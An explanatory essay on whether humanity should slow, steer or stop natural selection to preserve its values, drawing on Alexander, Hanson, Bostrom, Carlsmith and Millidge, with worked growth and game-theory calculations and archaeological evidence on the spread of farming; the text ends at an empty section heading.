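# Keeping human values or letting evolution run: is it worth slowing or stopping natural selection to preserve what we value?

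## What is the choice between preserving values and letting evolution continue?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies than others become more common in a population. It shaped the human capacities for love, play and art. It can act on customs, firms and software as well as genes. Nothing in the process guarantees that the things people value will keep spreading. Some writers in philosophy, economics and the study of long-term risk therefore want to slow, steer or stop selection, while others would let it run and let values change too.

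The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that unrestrained competition rewards whoever gives up something valuable for an advantage, so art, science, philosophy and love eventually disappear. He wants to put those things ahead of competition, and he hopes for an artificial superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end it. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply, credits competition with most of what has gone right in the history of life. He accepts that evolution will keep changing our descendants, including their values, and thinks that installing a permanent ruler to prevent this would be more dangerous than letting it happen.

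### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares his 1970 and 1978 versions. In the 1978 version, individuals must differ (variation), offspring must on average resemble their parents more than other individuals (heredity), and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Lewontin had organisms in mind, but none of the conditions requires DNA, so other things might meet them too.

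Darwin used wolves to illustrate what we now call genetic evolution. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, and after enough generations most of the population has them.

People inherit customs through teaching and imitation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* includes norms and institutional rules among the things passed on this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that human groups differ in habits and know-how and that social learning maintains these differences. The standard example of the remaining condition, differential reproduction, is farming. On Guive Assadi's plausible reading of the evidence in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers could, their numbers grew, and they tended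 to win when the two groups fought over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers also ate worse and suffered more disease. So farming was fit in the technical sense that it spread well in its environment, but it was bad for many of the people who practised it.

Natural selection can also act on a firm's habits. Suppose one grocery chain has a cheaper way of managing its stock. It makes more money, opens more branches and trains the new staff in the same routine, while chains with costlier routines close. The routine spreads even if nobody compares it with the alternatives.

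Customs and firms resemble genes less closely, because people copy them on purpose and improve them before passing them on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this inheritance of acquired improvements in AI systems and examines how it changes the speed of adaptation. A resemblance to evolution is also not enough to establish selection. In *Cultural Selection*, Tim Lewens (2024) says culture shows a pattern of descent with modification that resembles Darwinian evolution, but a language could show that pattern through inheritance and copying errors alone, without any version having an advantage. Developers routinely select among AI models, as *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) observes, but modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, since many models are single units that produce no variants of their own.

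Where the conditions do hold, the arithmetic is short. Let p be the share of a population that carries variant A and q the share that carries variant B, and let a and b be their fitnesses, here the average number of copies that each leaves. In the next generation the share of A is

p′ = pa / (pa + qb)

If A starts at 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more copies than B each generation, it passes 50 per cent after 49 generations and 99 per cent after 97. Fitness here measures only the number of copies, so A being a kinder custom than B affects the result only if kindness changes that number.

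Selection does not always end with a single winner. If each variant does better when it is rare, the population settles at a stable mixture, and Darwin used his theory to explain plants that keep two or three forms of flower. So competition alone does not show that one way of life must take over. Selection also depends on how fast variants reproduce. If two variants leave the same number of offspring on average but one reproduces in half the time, that one will still spread. This matters for anything that copies itself faster than people do.

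### Selection, drift and deliberate choice

A variant can also spread or disappear for reasons unrelated to its characteristics, which biologists call drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* describes one account in which selection and drift are both kinds of sampling, where some members of one generation become the parents of the next. On this account, heritable differences help cause the differences in reproductive success in selection but not in drift. Drift is like drawing coloured balls from an urn while blindfolded. A large sample will roughly match the mix in the urn, but a small one may easily contain no red balls.

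Selection and chance are hard to tell apart in practice. Biologists have argued since the 1950s over which of them explains why some populations of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* are mostly pink and others mostly yellow or brown. Customs raise the same problem. If a party of forty settlers happens to include no musicians, the town they found may have no music, even though music would have neither helped nor harmed it. Curbing competition would not prevent that kind of loss.

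Deliberate optimisation differs from both because somebody has a goal and judges the options against it. Darwin's comparison of nature to a breeder is useful partly because it fails on this point, since natural selection has no target like the bird a pigeon breeder has in mind.

Many real cases mix selection with design. Businesses compete for customers and politicians for votes under rules that people made for a purpose. For Assadi, the important difference is between competition that some actor set up deliberately and competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions serving no coherent purpose. AI development may move from the first kind towards the second. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from the fact that AI systems increasingly help design their successors, so the traits of future systems will depend both on human engineering and on how well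 earlier systems propagate their descendants. At first, humans will decide which systems receive computing resources, which is close to breeding, but how long they will keep doing so is an open question.

In this literature, "value drift" means gradual change in what a person, population or line of descendants cares about, whatever the cause. Hanson uses it for changes caused by competition, which a biologist would call selection rather than drift.

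### What could be lost, and what could be kept

Value drift may be harmless or even an improvement, whereas value erosion is a lasting loss of future value that occurs because competition rewards giving up what is valuable. Assadi credits the term "value erosion" to the political scientist Allan Dafoe and contrasts it with a neutral term, "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could turn out well. It could also contain much value and still be a catastrophe, if it fell drastically short of what had been possible.

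The opposite hazard is lock-in, in which some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could hold a civilisation's values constant, because they need not age or die and people might reset them if their goals changed. Such systems would preserve bad values as reliably as good ones.

In the Malthusian condition, population grows until the average member has only enough to survive and reproduce. Most people today live well above that level. Assadi, drawing on Hanson, argues that this may be temporary. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then bring it back down to subsistence.

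These possibilities threaten different things, and "preserving humanity" is ambiguous between them. It can mean keeping human beings, keeping human values, or keeping the things that those values favour, such as friendship, music and conscious enjoyment. Each can survive without the others:

- Human beings could persist with other values, for example if people a thousand years from now found friendship a waste of time.
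- Human values could persist without human beings, in digital minds that cared about what people care about now.
- The values could persist while the valued things disappeared. In a Malthusian world everyone might love music and nobody have an hour to spare for it.
- Valued things can exist where nobody values them. Birds sang long before anyone was there to find it beautiful.

A policy that protects one of the three may not protect the others. For example, guaranteeing the survival of the species would not protect art, and a policy that kept human values from changing would not by itself provide the resources to act on them.

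Anyone who wants to preserve "human values" also has to say how specific those values are. Nobody in the debate wants to preserve something as specific as this decade's taste in clothes, and a value as general as wanting to have descendants would survive almost any amount of selection. Hanson raises this objection to Alexander, who seems to want something in between but does not say exactly where, or why everyone else should care about the same level.

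The distinction between values and valued things also affects whether the choice can wait. Assadi describes two ways competition might shape the long run. It might settle into a stable pattern of practices that the participants dislike and would still want to change if they got the chance. Or it might change what the participants value, so that anyone who later gained the power to stop competing and choose would do so with values that competition had already shaped. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness because it does not help them compete.

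### Four questions in one dispute

We can study empirically which traits and customs selection will spread, how fast, and what they will displace, but whether the results are good is a question of value that counting offspring cannot settle. Assadi treats selective fitness and moral desirability as different properties. They may be correlated, since the present world contains many good things and is largely the result of evolutionary processes, but showing that the correlation is perfect would take further argument.

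Then there is the practical question of whether anyone could control the process. Assadi offers a way to measure this, as the gap between two probabilities:

tractability = P(value erosion if nobody acts) − P(value erosion given the best effort people could reasonably make)

Choosing between preserving values and letting evolution continue may make little difference to the outcome. Value erosion is most worrying if competition leaves decision-makers little room to shape history, and in that case their attempts to prevent it are also likely to fail.

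Controlling evolution might not be worthwhile even if it worked, because a world government strong enough to restrain competition could become a tyranny. People would have no other society to compare it with or flee to.

Alexander and Hanson disagree on nearly all of this at once, which makes their exchange hard to follow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Alexander's reasoning roughly as follows. Competition rewards power, and power is independent of goodness, so anyone who sacrifices goodness for power becomes more likely to win. Carlsmith points out that much depends on facts the argument does not supply, such as how uncompetitive the various kinds of goodness are and how much coordination to expect from minds more intelligent than ours. Hanson answers that competition has run for about four billion years without destroying all value, and that the lives it produced seem to him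 to have been worth living on average. That second claim is a moral judgement, which someone more troubled by animal suffering could reject without disputing any of the biology. One could also consistently share Alexander's forecast and Hanson's fear of a single ruler.

### Four positions

Stopping selection altogether would require removing one of Lewontin's conditions, by preventing new variants, breaking inheritance, or making all variants leave the same number of copies. Alexander comes closest to wanting this. He proposes "a Gardener over the entire universe" who optimises for human values. This would in effect be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. He concedes that central control risks producing a Stalin, and that without it every destructive competition continues. Carlsmith reads him as ultimately willing to accept a substantial risk of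 a Stalin.

Steering lets selection continue but changes what succeeds. In the formula above, it alters a and b. Laws against fraud steer firms by penalising dishonesty enough that cheats stop expanding. A rule that binds only some competitors can give the others an advantage, so Assadi looks to a world government or strong coordination among many parties to bind everyone who matters. Assadi also considers technology that favours defence so heavily that a community could ignore its rivals, which would protect the community without steering anyone else. The line between steering and stopping is blurry, and a Gardener might well keep some contests going because they are useful.

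Hanson accepts modest change. He has preferences about what his descendants will value, but within the range he considers plausible he does not feel much at risk, and certainly not enough to justify a desperate gamble. He imagines a future in which people grow so used to communicating by text that most of them lose interest in music. They enjoy other arts, and music becomes a niche taste. He does not find that terrible. But he also expects continued competition to produce, fairly soon on evolutionary timescales, descendants who value reproduction directly and abstractly, which is a larger change than the loss of music and hard to see as modest. His later argument about cultural drift, that cultures go astray when selection on them weakens, gives him a further reason to want competition to continue.

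A last group would welcome whatever wins. Carlsmith associates this view with the philosopher Nick Land and with the extreme end of accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological and economic growth. Most people who use that label hold a milder view. They expect unrestrained markets and technology to lead to a great deal of conscious flourishing, a prediction that evidence could overturn. The extreme version treats strength itself as the standard, so no evidence could count against the outcome. Carlsmith asks whether its adherents would still cheer if the winner filled prison camps, or if it were a blight of self-replicating machines without consciousness. Winning shows only that the winner was able to win. He adds that for anyone who merely wants to be on the side of the eventual winner, the most likely candidate is entropy, which would prevail without their support.

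## How could selection remove the things people value?

A small difference in growth rates is enough, if it lasts. Suppose a population contains two types, one growing at rate r1 a year and the other at rate r2. Dividing the number of the first type by the number of the second gives the odds. Over t years the odds change by the factor

e^((r1 − r2)t)

Shares depend only on the gap between the growth rates. Rates of 3 and 2 per cent produce the same shares as rates of 0 and minus 1 per cent.

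Suppose 99 per cent of a society keep some evenings free for music and conversation, while 1 per cent give up leisure altogether and spend their extra earnings on raising more children, who grow up to do the same. The hard workers' numbers grow by 3 per cent a year and everyone else's by 2 per cent. After t years, the ratio of hard workers to everyone else has grown by a factor of e^(0.01t). They make up half the population when that factor reaches 99, after about 460 years, and 99 per cent after about 920 years. If the growth rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same change would take ten times as long.

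The hard workers have not robbed or killed anyone, and the leisured type keeps growing. At 2 per cent a year, it is about 9,800 times as numerous after 460 years and about 96 million times as numerous after 920. Any real population would run out of room long before that. Once the total stops growing, one type can grow only if the other shrinks. In a population fixed at ten billion, the same gap in growth rates would reduce the leisured type from 9.9 billion to 100 million over 920 years. After about 2,800 years, only one leisured person would remain.

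*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two senses of being "outcompeted". It applies them to eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and do worthwhile things for their own sake. These agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom doubts that they could hold on to their property forever against competitors who kept getting stronger. Even if they could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something more meaningful. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned, but more efficient rivals would usually reach unclaimed territory first.

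This claim is about lost opportunity, so it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a falling share is not necessarily a loss. Bostrom accepts that agents with no inner life, such as robots that own property, could leave eudaemonic agents better off by adding more to the total than they took. In the example above, the leisured type's millionfold growth is a bad result only if that type would have had more people, or better lives, without the hard workers.

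### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

In his paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, evolution led from unconscious life to minds and language, and cultural and technological development then brought science and longer lives, so we can expect evolution to continue in desirable directions.

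One of his replies is that the record may be due to luck. Suppose life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose. Every creature able to think about how evolution tends to go would still live on one of the other planets and find a long history of success behind it. We would see the same history if success were nearly inevitable. This is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers exist only where things went well. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence that evolution tends to go well.

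The argument removes a reason for optimism without giving one for pessimism, and Bostrom says that a much more careful study of evolutionary history might overcome it. It also applies best to the steps that had to happen before anyone could ask the question. Those steps didn't include modern medicine or novels, so the gains of recent centuries are less affected. For those gains, Bostrom's stronger reply is that even a trend that was nearly inevitable in the past can end when conditions change. He wants readers to be agnostic about whether the trend will continue, and he describes two scenarios in which intelligence and complexity keep increasing while everything we care about disappears.

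In the first scenario, human minds are scanned from brains and run as software. Some of these uploads make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can isolate parts of a mind, called modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload that used to do its own accounts starts renting an arithmetic module, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that makes its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

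Selection might leave an enormously productive economy in which nobody is conscious. We value companies and states for what they do for people, and we see nothing wrong in deleting a piece of code. Bostrom says a future society made up only of such things would, in a sense, be uninhabited. He thinks a conscious mind running on a computer would matter as much as a biological one, so his objection is not to silicon. Assadi compares the possible loss of consciousness to whales losing their feet, which shows that a trait can disappear simply because it no longer helps.

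Two steps in this argument are uncertain. Outsourcing might stop at roughly human-sized minds, because a mathematical module may work well only with a language module built to fit it. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to rely on it, since human minds may be the best design only for human neurons. It is also unclear whether a network of specialised modules would be conscious. He leaves open what we should think of such alien minds, and says this may depend on their precise nature.

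In Bostrom's other scenario the workers are still conscious, so it does not depend on any theory of consciousness. The fittest way of life is endless, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport disappear, along with the other activities people enjoy for their own sake. Our taste for them was adaptive in the past, and he asks why we should be confident that it will remain so.

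### Why present comfort may not last

Many people today have free time and money to spare, and few try to have as many descendants as they can. Bostrom explains this apparent evidence against both scenarios by arguing that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning our inherited dispositions have not caught up with our circumstances. A man who wanted to maximise his offspring would donate as much as possible to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because people evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which until recently were enough to keep them reproducing.

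If technology and society froze in their present state, Bostrom expects the gap to close. People might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success, or an aversion to contraception. Cultural change could close it sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, oppose birth control and regard large families as a blessing, and he gives their average as nine children per woman. By contrast, he cites a finding that university-educated women had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. These figures show that beliefs and ways of life can affect family size, but not that the differences will persist for centuries, as the growth calculation requires.

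Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) put economic growth over the previous three decades at about 3 per cent a year, against population growth of just over 1 per cent. Part of the reason for the gap is that a couple can have only about one child a year, and the child takes well over a decade to mature.

Uploads would have neither constraint. A copy is an adult from the moment it starts running, and Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. Resources could not keep up, because even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain territory at a rate proportional to t², while unrestrained copying grows like e^t. Between years 100 and 200 of such an expansion, the volume of space within reach would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled only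 once a year would grow by a factor of about 10^30.

A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Without the guarantee, incomes would fall until few uploads could afford to copy themselves, and the Malthusian condition would return. An upload that spent an hour on music might then be unable to pay for its next hour of computing, while one that never stopped working could save enough for another copy. This argument assumes that no law or custom effectively limits copying. If one did, uploads could stay rich.

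### Alexander's general pattern

Bostrom's scenarios need future technology, but Alexander thinks competition in many existing institutions already rewards people for sacrificing things they value. Once every remaining competitor has made the same sacrifice, it gives none of them an advantage, and they are all worse off than before. The process repeats when they can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else.

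One of his examples is an imaginary island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and spend their time making art. They breed until the island holds ten thousand, the most it can support, and then some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so its share grows, and eventually no rat makes art. Any rat that revives it will have few descendants.

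Another example comes from American suburbs, where parents compete for houses near good schools. A family with two incomes can outbid a family with one, so more families take on a second job. This adds no houses near good schools, so if every family does it, they end up with much the same houses as before and less time at home with their children.

On the island, selection has removed the value itself, because rats who do not care for art have replaced those who did. The suburban parents still want to be at home. They have lost that time through incentives, without any difference in who reproduces, and a rule that bound all of them could give it back. Many of Alexander's examples, including arms races and corporate welfare, are closer to the suburbs than to the island. They show that competition can make everyone worse off, but they are weak evidence that it changes what people care about.

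Alexander also explains why the world is not already like the rats' island. We have spare resources for the moment. Human bodies have limits, so even a slave owner who cares only about output has to let slaves eat and sleep. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, and governments and social norms punish some of the worst behaviour. He expects technology to weaken most of these protections. Robots do not need sleep, for example, and an employer who uses them does not have to offer wages that people will accept.

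Selection will remove a value that can be traded for an advantage only if competition is so tight that no one survives being slightly inefficient. Real competition is often looser. A family firm whose owners prefer to close on Sundays may do so for generations, even if rivals earn more, as long as it covers its costs. Alexander distinguishes competition intense enough to drive everyone to subsistence from weaker kinds that only stop institutions from improving.

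### What would spread through space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) built a formal model of a case with no slack to find out what a wave of interstellar colonisation would look like after travelling for a very long time. He wanted to know this partly to find out whether such a wave could have passed our solar system without our noticing. In the model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars. The seeds grow into colonies, which launch seeds of their own. The colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay, how far to send their seeds, and how fast and how tough to make them.

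Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce a claim before arriving. He does not assume that the first colonists want to expand as fast as possible. After enough time, the colonists at the front will be descendants of those who did whatever kept them there.

The main result follows from a simple count. If a colony has resources R after paying its fixed costs, each seed costs C to launch, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, then the expected number of surviving seeds is

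G = R / (C × A)

The speed of the front is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, divided by the time between their landings. If G were regularly above 1 at the front, colonists there could launch a little earlier, accept fewer surviving seeds and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead of everyone else, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until there were no surplus surviving seeds to give up, so G equals 1 at a stable front. On average, one seed per colony survives to found another colony, however many are launched, so a colony that launches a million loses an average of 999,999.

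If the risk of destruction is constant over the journey, doubling a seed's toughness reduces the number needed for one survivor from A to the square root of A. When A is a trillion, colonists at the front would value a million seeds of double toughness as much as a trillion ordinary ones. They would have little reason to spend resources on a comfortable life at home, since those resources could have helped them keep up.

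In Hanson's model, colonists who fell behind would also use what they had to chase the front, if they kept their ancestors' preferences. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists turn resources that support fast growth into seeds for new colonies, most of which die. Slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, may never be worth the delay, so large amounts of matter and energy could go unused.

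These results depend on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson assumes short hops and therefore many generations. It describes settlement by long-range jumps, which involves few generations and so gives selection less opportunity to act, though competition might still push settlers towards other strategies. Hanson's model also holds technology fixed, and he says it needs more work on property rights, coordination among colonies and slower waves of colonists with different preferences. In Hanson's (2008) *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. The model also allows colonists with other aims to imitate the fastest ones for as long as the race lasts.

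### The spread of farming

Archaeologists and geneticists can test Assadi's reading of the spread of farming, whereas nobody can check a model of interstellar colonisation against history. His reading is right only if farming spread mainly because farmers multiplied, and if it made life worse for many of them.

The evidence on how farming spread in Europe is fairly strong. Foragers might have learned to farm from their neighbours, or farmers might have had more surviving children and moved into new land. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, tested these possibilities with mathematical models, computer simulations of individual people, and ancestry estimates from 618 ancient Europeans. Archaeologists had already found that farming advanced by roughly a kilometre a year. In the simulations, the speed hardly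 depended on how readily foragers learned to farm, so it could not show how farming had spread.

If many foragers in Europe had taken up farming, ancient DNA would show much more forager ancestry in later populations. LaPolice and colleagues conclude that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any year, and that nearly everyone found partners within their own group. So farming spread mostly by inheritance within growing families, which is much closer to selection than to people copying their neighbours. The two groups did mix somewhat, and modern Europeans still have about 10 to 15 per cent hunter-gatherer ancestry.

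The shift to farming probably led people to have more children. According to the review *Paleopathology Meets Public Health*, it added an estimated two births per woman. The evidence is a sudden rise in the share of young people's skeletons in cemeteries.

Many early farmers seem to have been in worse health. Short skeletons can indicate poor food or disease in childhood, but the farmers might also have inherited genes for shorter stature. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) combined bone measurements and DNA from the same 167 prehistoric Europeans to separate these explanations. Early farmers were shorter than expected from their genes. Poor nutrition, more disease or both may explain part of the difference.

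The harm was neither universal nor permanent. For *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe, spanning about eight thousand years. The first farmers were shorter and lighter than both the foragers before them and the farmers who came later. Recovery took thousands of years and was greatest among central European women. These foragers lived beside the Danube, where fish were plentiful and reliable, so they may have been unusually well fed.

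Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. The review *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a systematic survey that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents, but it also describes regions where height stayed the same or increased. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* notes that in many regions foragers and farmers differed less in body size, diet and disease than the classic studies suggested.

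Skeletons show little about free time, so researchers have looked at living people. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) studied the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom forage while others have taken up farming. Comparing members of one people avoids many of the differences between distant societies. The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) reports that those who take up farming work about ten hours more a week, with the largest effect on women. The Agta live in the modern world, so this figure can't be applied directly to the Stone Age, but it makes the hard workers in the opening calculation more plausible.

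This evidence largely supports Assadi's reading, at least for Europe, but not the stronger claim that competition eventually removes everything people value. Farmers inherited fields and techniques, but not necessarily a love of hard work. They still had families, friends and music. Their bodies had also largely recovered after several thousand years, though this was too late for the early farmers and the foragers they displaced.

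### What the argument needs

The growth calculation holds only if children, students or copies share the values that made their parents successful. If many don't, having larger families may not spread those values. Suppose a sect has nine children per couple, but only one child in five stays and raises a similar family. That leaves 1.8 successors for every two parents, so the sect shrinks unless it attracts converts. Bostrom notes that the Hutterites have grown despite high defection rates. Uploads could pass on their values far more faithfully. Perfect copying would also prevent accidental new variants, but selection could still act on existing differences. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would copy themselves freely and give up leisure if it helped.

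The value must also slow growth overall, after counting any benefits. An hour of music takes an hour away from work, but if rested people work better, they may make up the difference. If art attracts allies or friendship makes trade easier, selection may favour both. Bostrom considers whether play and display might survive because they advertise hidden strengths, but doubts that we can rely on this. The slowdown must also come from holding the value, not just from acting on it. A mind that loves music but puts off listening until it would no longer slow growth might reproduce just as fast as one that doesn't care about music. Neither Bostrom nor Alexander measures how much particular values slow growth, so their pessimism about those values is only as reliable as their guesses.

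Finally, selection takes time. The hard workers needed 460 years to become half the population, and they had to keep their advantage throughout. In recent history, technology has changed too fast for that. Assadi compares this to the saying that generals always fight the last war. A practice that suits one level of technology has little time to spread before technology changes again and a different practice works better. This may be why countries can keep policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels.

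Assadi warns that the protection could end if technological progress slows, because the same practices would then stay advantageous long enough to take over. Faster reproduction could have the same effect. If uploads that gave up leisure grew by 3 per cent a day and those that kept it grew by 2 per cent, instead of at those rates per year, the first type would go from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 460 days.

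## Does competition also produce love, play and art?

Animals have lived close to subsistence for most of the history of life, yet many of them play, sing and look after one another. Humans descend from such animals and had music long before they had spare wealth. Alexander's imagined rats, by contrast, gave up art because food was scarce. Anyone who expects hard competition to destroy love, play and art has to explain how they arose under it.

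### The record so far

Hanson claims that competition has, on average, produced lives worth living. His evidence is a history that includes at least half a billion years of creatures with brains and about a hundred billion human lives. He expects Alexander to reply that creatures usually got what they wanted only because selection kept changing their wants to suit their circumstances. That would not comfort someone who wants particular values to last.

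Thinking creatures can only observe a history in which they survived, so their survival is weak evidence that competition is safe. This observation selection effect has little bearing on how well their lives went, because observers could have evolved on a planet where nearly every animal was miserable.

Earth may be such a planet. Suppose a pair of frogs produces 10,000 eggs over its lifetime. If the population is stable, on average only two of the offspring survive to breed. If tadpoles can suffer and every life counts equally, the average frog's life is short and ends badly, even if adult frogs live pleasantly. Hanson could answer that tadpoles feel nothing, or that longer and richer lives should count for more. His average depends on these assumptions, and the length of the record does not settle them. His claim about human lives is easier to check, because we can ask people whether they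 are glad to be alive.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples of destructive competition, which Alexander calls Moloch, and notes how such situations usually turn out. Coffee growers do not keep poisoning their customers, most communities get most people to do their share, and people in Malthusian conditions usually have some life outside work. He doubts that luck could explain such consistently good outcomes. The observation selection effect cannot explain them either, because people could easily exist in a world with poisoned coffee.

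Mowshowitz thinks pessimists treat the world as if it were under perfect competition, which in economics means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, complete information and no transport costs. Competition in such a market pushes the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, leaving none of the slack that real firms often have. He also suspects, though he says he has yet to justify it, that people often give up what they value to be seen doing so, since the sacrifice itself seldom makes them more efficient.

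He is optimistic, but he concedes that this resistance would fail against an artificial general intelligence or any similarly strong optimiser. Alexander could accept much of the list, because he also thinks spare resources and physical limits protect us for now. Their disagreement is mostly about the present. To judge whether love or art could survive much harder competition, we need to know what they did for the animals that have them.

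### Why competition does not leave a single winner

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked whether perhaps trillions of competing AI systems with no ruler would all turn into identical maximisers of power and reproduction. He doubts it because plankton compete intensely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others.

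One reason is that most advantages have diminishing returns. The second extra inch of leg helps a wolf less than the first. Animals also have limited energy, so one that grows heavier armour has less left for speed or eggs. No species can be best at everything. Each successful species also creates opportunities for others, as a tree does for the insects that eat its leaves and the birds that eat the insects.

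Millidge relies most on frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a variant depends on how common it is. When one species becomes abundant, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Suppose variant B always leaves one copy per generation, while variant A leaves 1.2 − 0.4p copies, where p is A's share of the population. When A is very rare, it leaves almost 1.2 copies and spreads. At 90 per cent of the population, it leaves 0.84 and declines. The population settles at half A and half B, where each leaves one copy. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker players band together against anyone about to take over.

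Frequency dependence is a good answer to the fear that everything will become the same, but it does little to show that anything valuable will remain, because a diverse world can still contain nothing we care about. Bostrom's economy of specialised modules with nobody conscious in it, for example, would be very diverse. Frequency dependence would protect musicians only if being rare gave them an advantage that outweighed the disadvantage of making music.

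### What affection, curiosity and anger are for

Millidge therefore needs to show that values like ours are useful. He objects to treating them as arbitrary products of evolution. Affection gives an animal allies who will help it when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity make it explore, so it finds better ways to live. Anger makes it punish cheats. He even defends envy, because resentment of the powerful helps prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to ignore everyone else. Many mammals seem to have some version of these drives.

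Millidge says human societies built more abstract values, such as duty, honour and justice, on top of the drives and taught these values to each new generation. The values also help large groups cooperate. Liberalism allows people who disagree about religion to trade and work together, and Millidge says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If cooperation is useful to almost any competitor, societies of AI systems might arrive at similar values independently.

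One commenter on the talk replied that evolution could have solved the same problems in other ways, and that tool-using social animals might have instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another pointed out that affection comes in degrees. In its simplest form, an animal merely associates a companion with food, while in its fullest, the animal seeks out particular friends, greets them in special ways, feels better when they are near and tries to help them. The simplest form is much more likely to evolve again than the fullest, so Millidge's argument becomes weaker the more of what we mean by friendship we want to preserve.

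### When cooperation pays

Cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and Millidge lists several. The agents must have roughly equal power, and both sides must be able to gain from their dealings. They need memory, reputation and a way to communicate. Cheating must be possible but punishable. The agents must also be unable to calculate the best action in every case.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes some of these conditions precise. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they meet only once, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

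Now suppose that after every round there is a probability w that they will meet again. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If both keep cooperating, each can expect

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A player who defects from the start gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which gives

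w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At w = 0.5 the players expect to meet only twice in total, so cooperation does not require a lifelong relationship.

Cooperation lasts only if there are enough cooperators. If w is 0.9, two retaliating cooperators earn 30 each over their whole relationship, while two permanent defectors earn 10 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 9 and the defector 14. In a population that mixes at random, cooperators therefore do better than defectors only if they make up more than one in seventeen, or about 6 per cent. Below that share, selection removes them. The same rules can thus sustain either cooperation or defection, depending on the share of cooperators at the start.

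Reputation matters because retaliation works only against a cheat whom people recognise. Suppose that after a first betrayal others recognise the cheat with probability q, and that otherwise they never do, so the cheat keeps collecting 5. The condition becomes

q × w ≥ 0.5

With w at 0.9, cooperation breaks down if people recognise fewer than about 56 per cent of cheats.

Millidge thinks that moral rules such as "do not steal" are rough summaries of this kind of calculation, which people cannot repeat for every decision. An agent with enough computing power would not need the rules, because it could work out each time whether to cooperate or betray. It might nearly always cooperate, but it would not have values in the moral philosophers' sense.

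### Power gaps, copies and mergers

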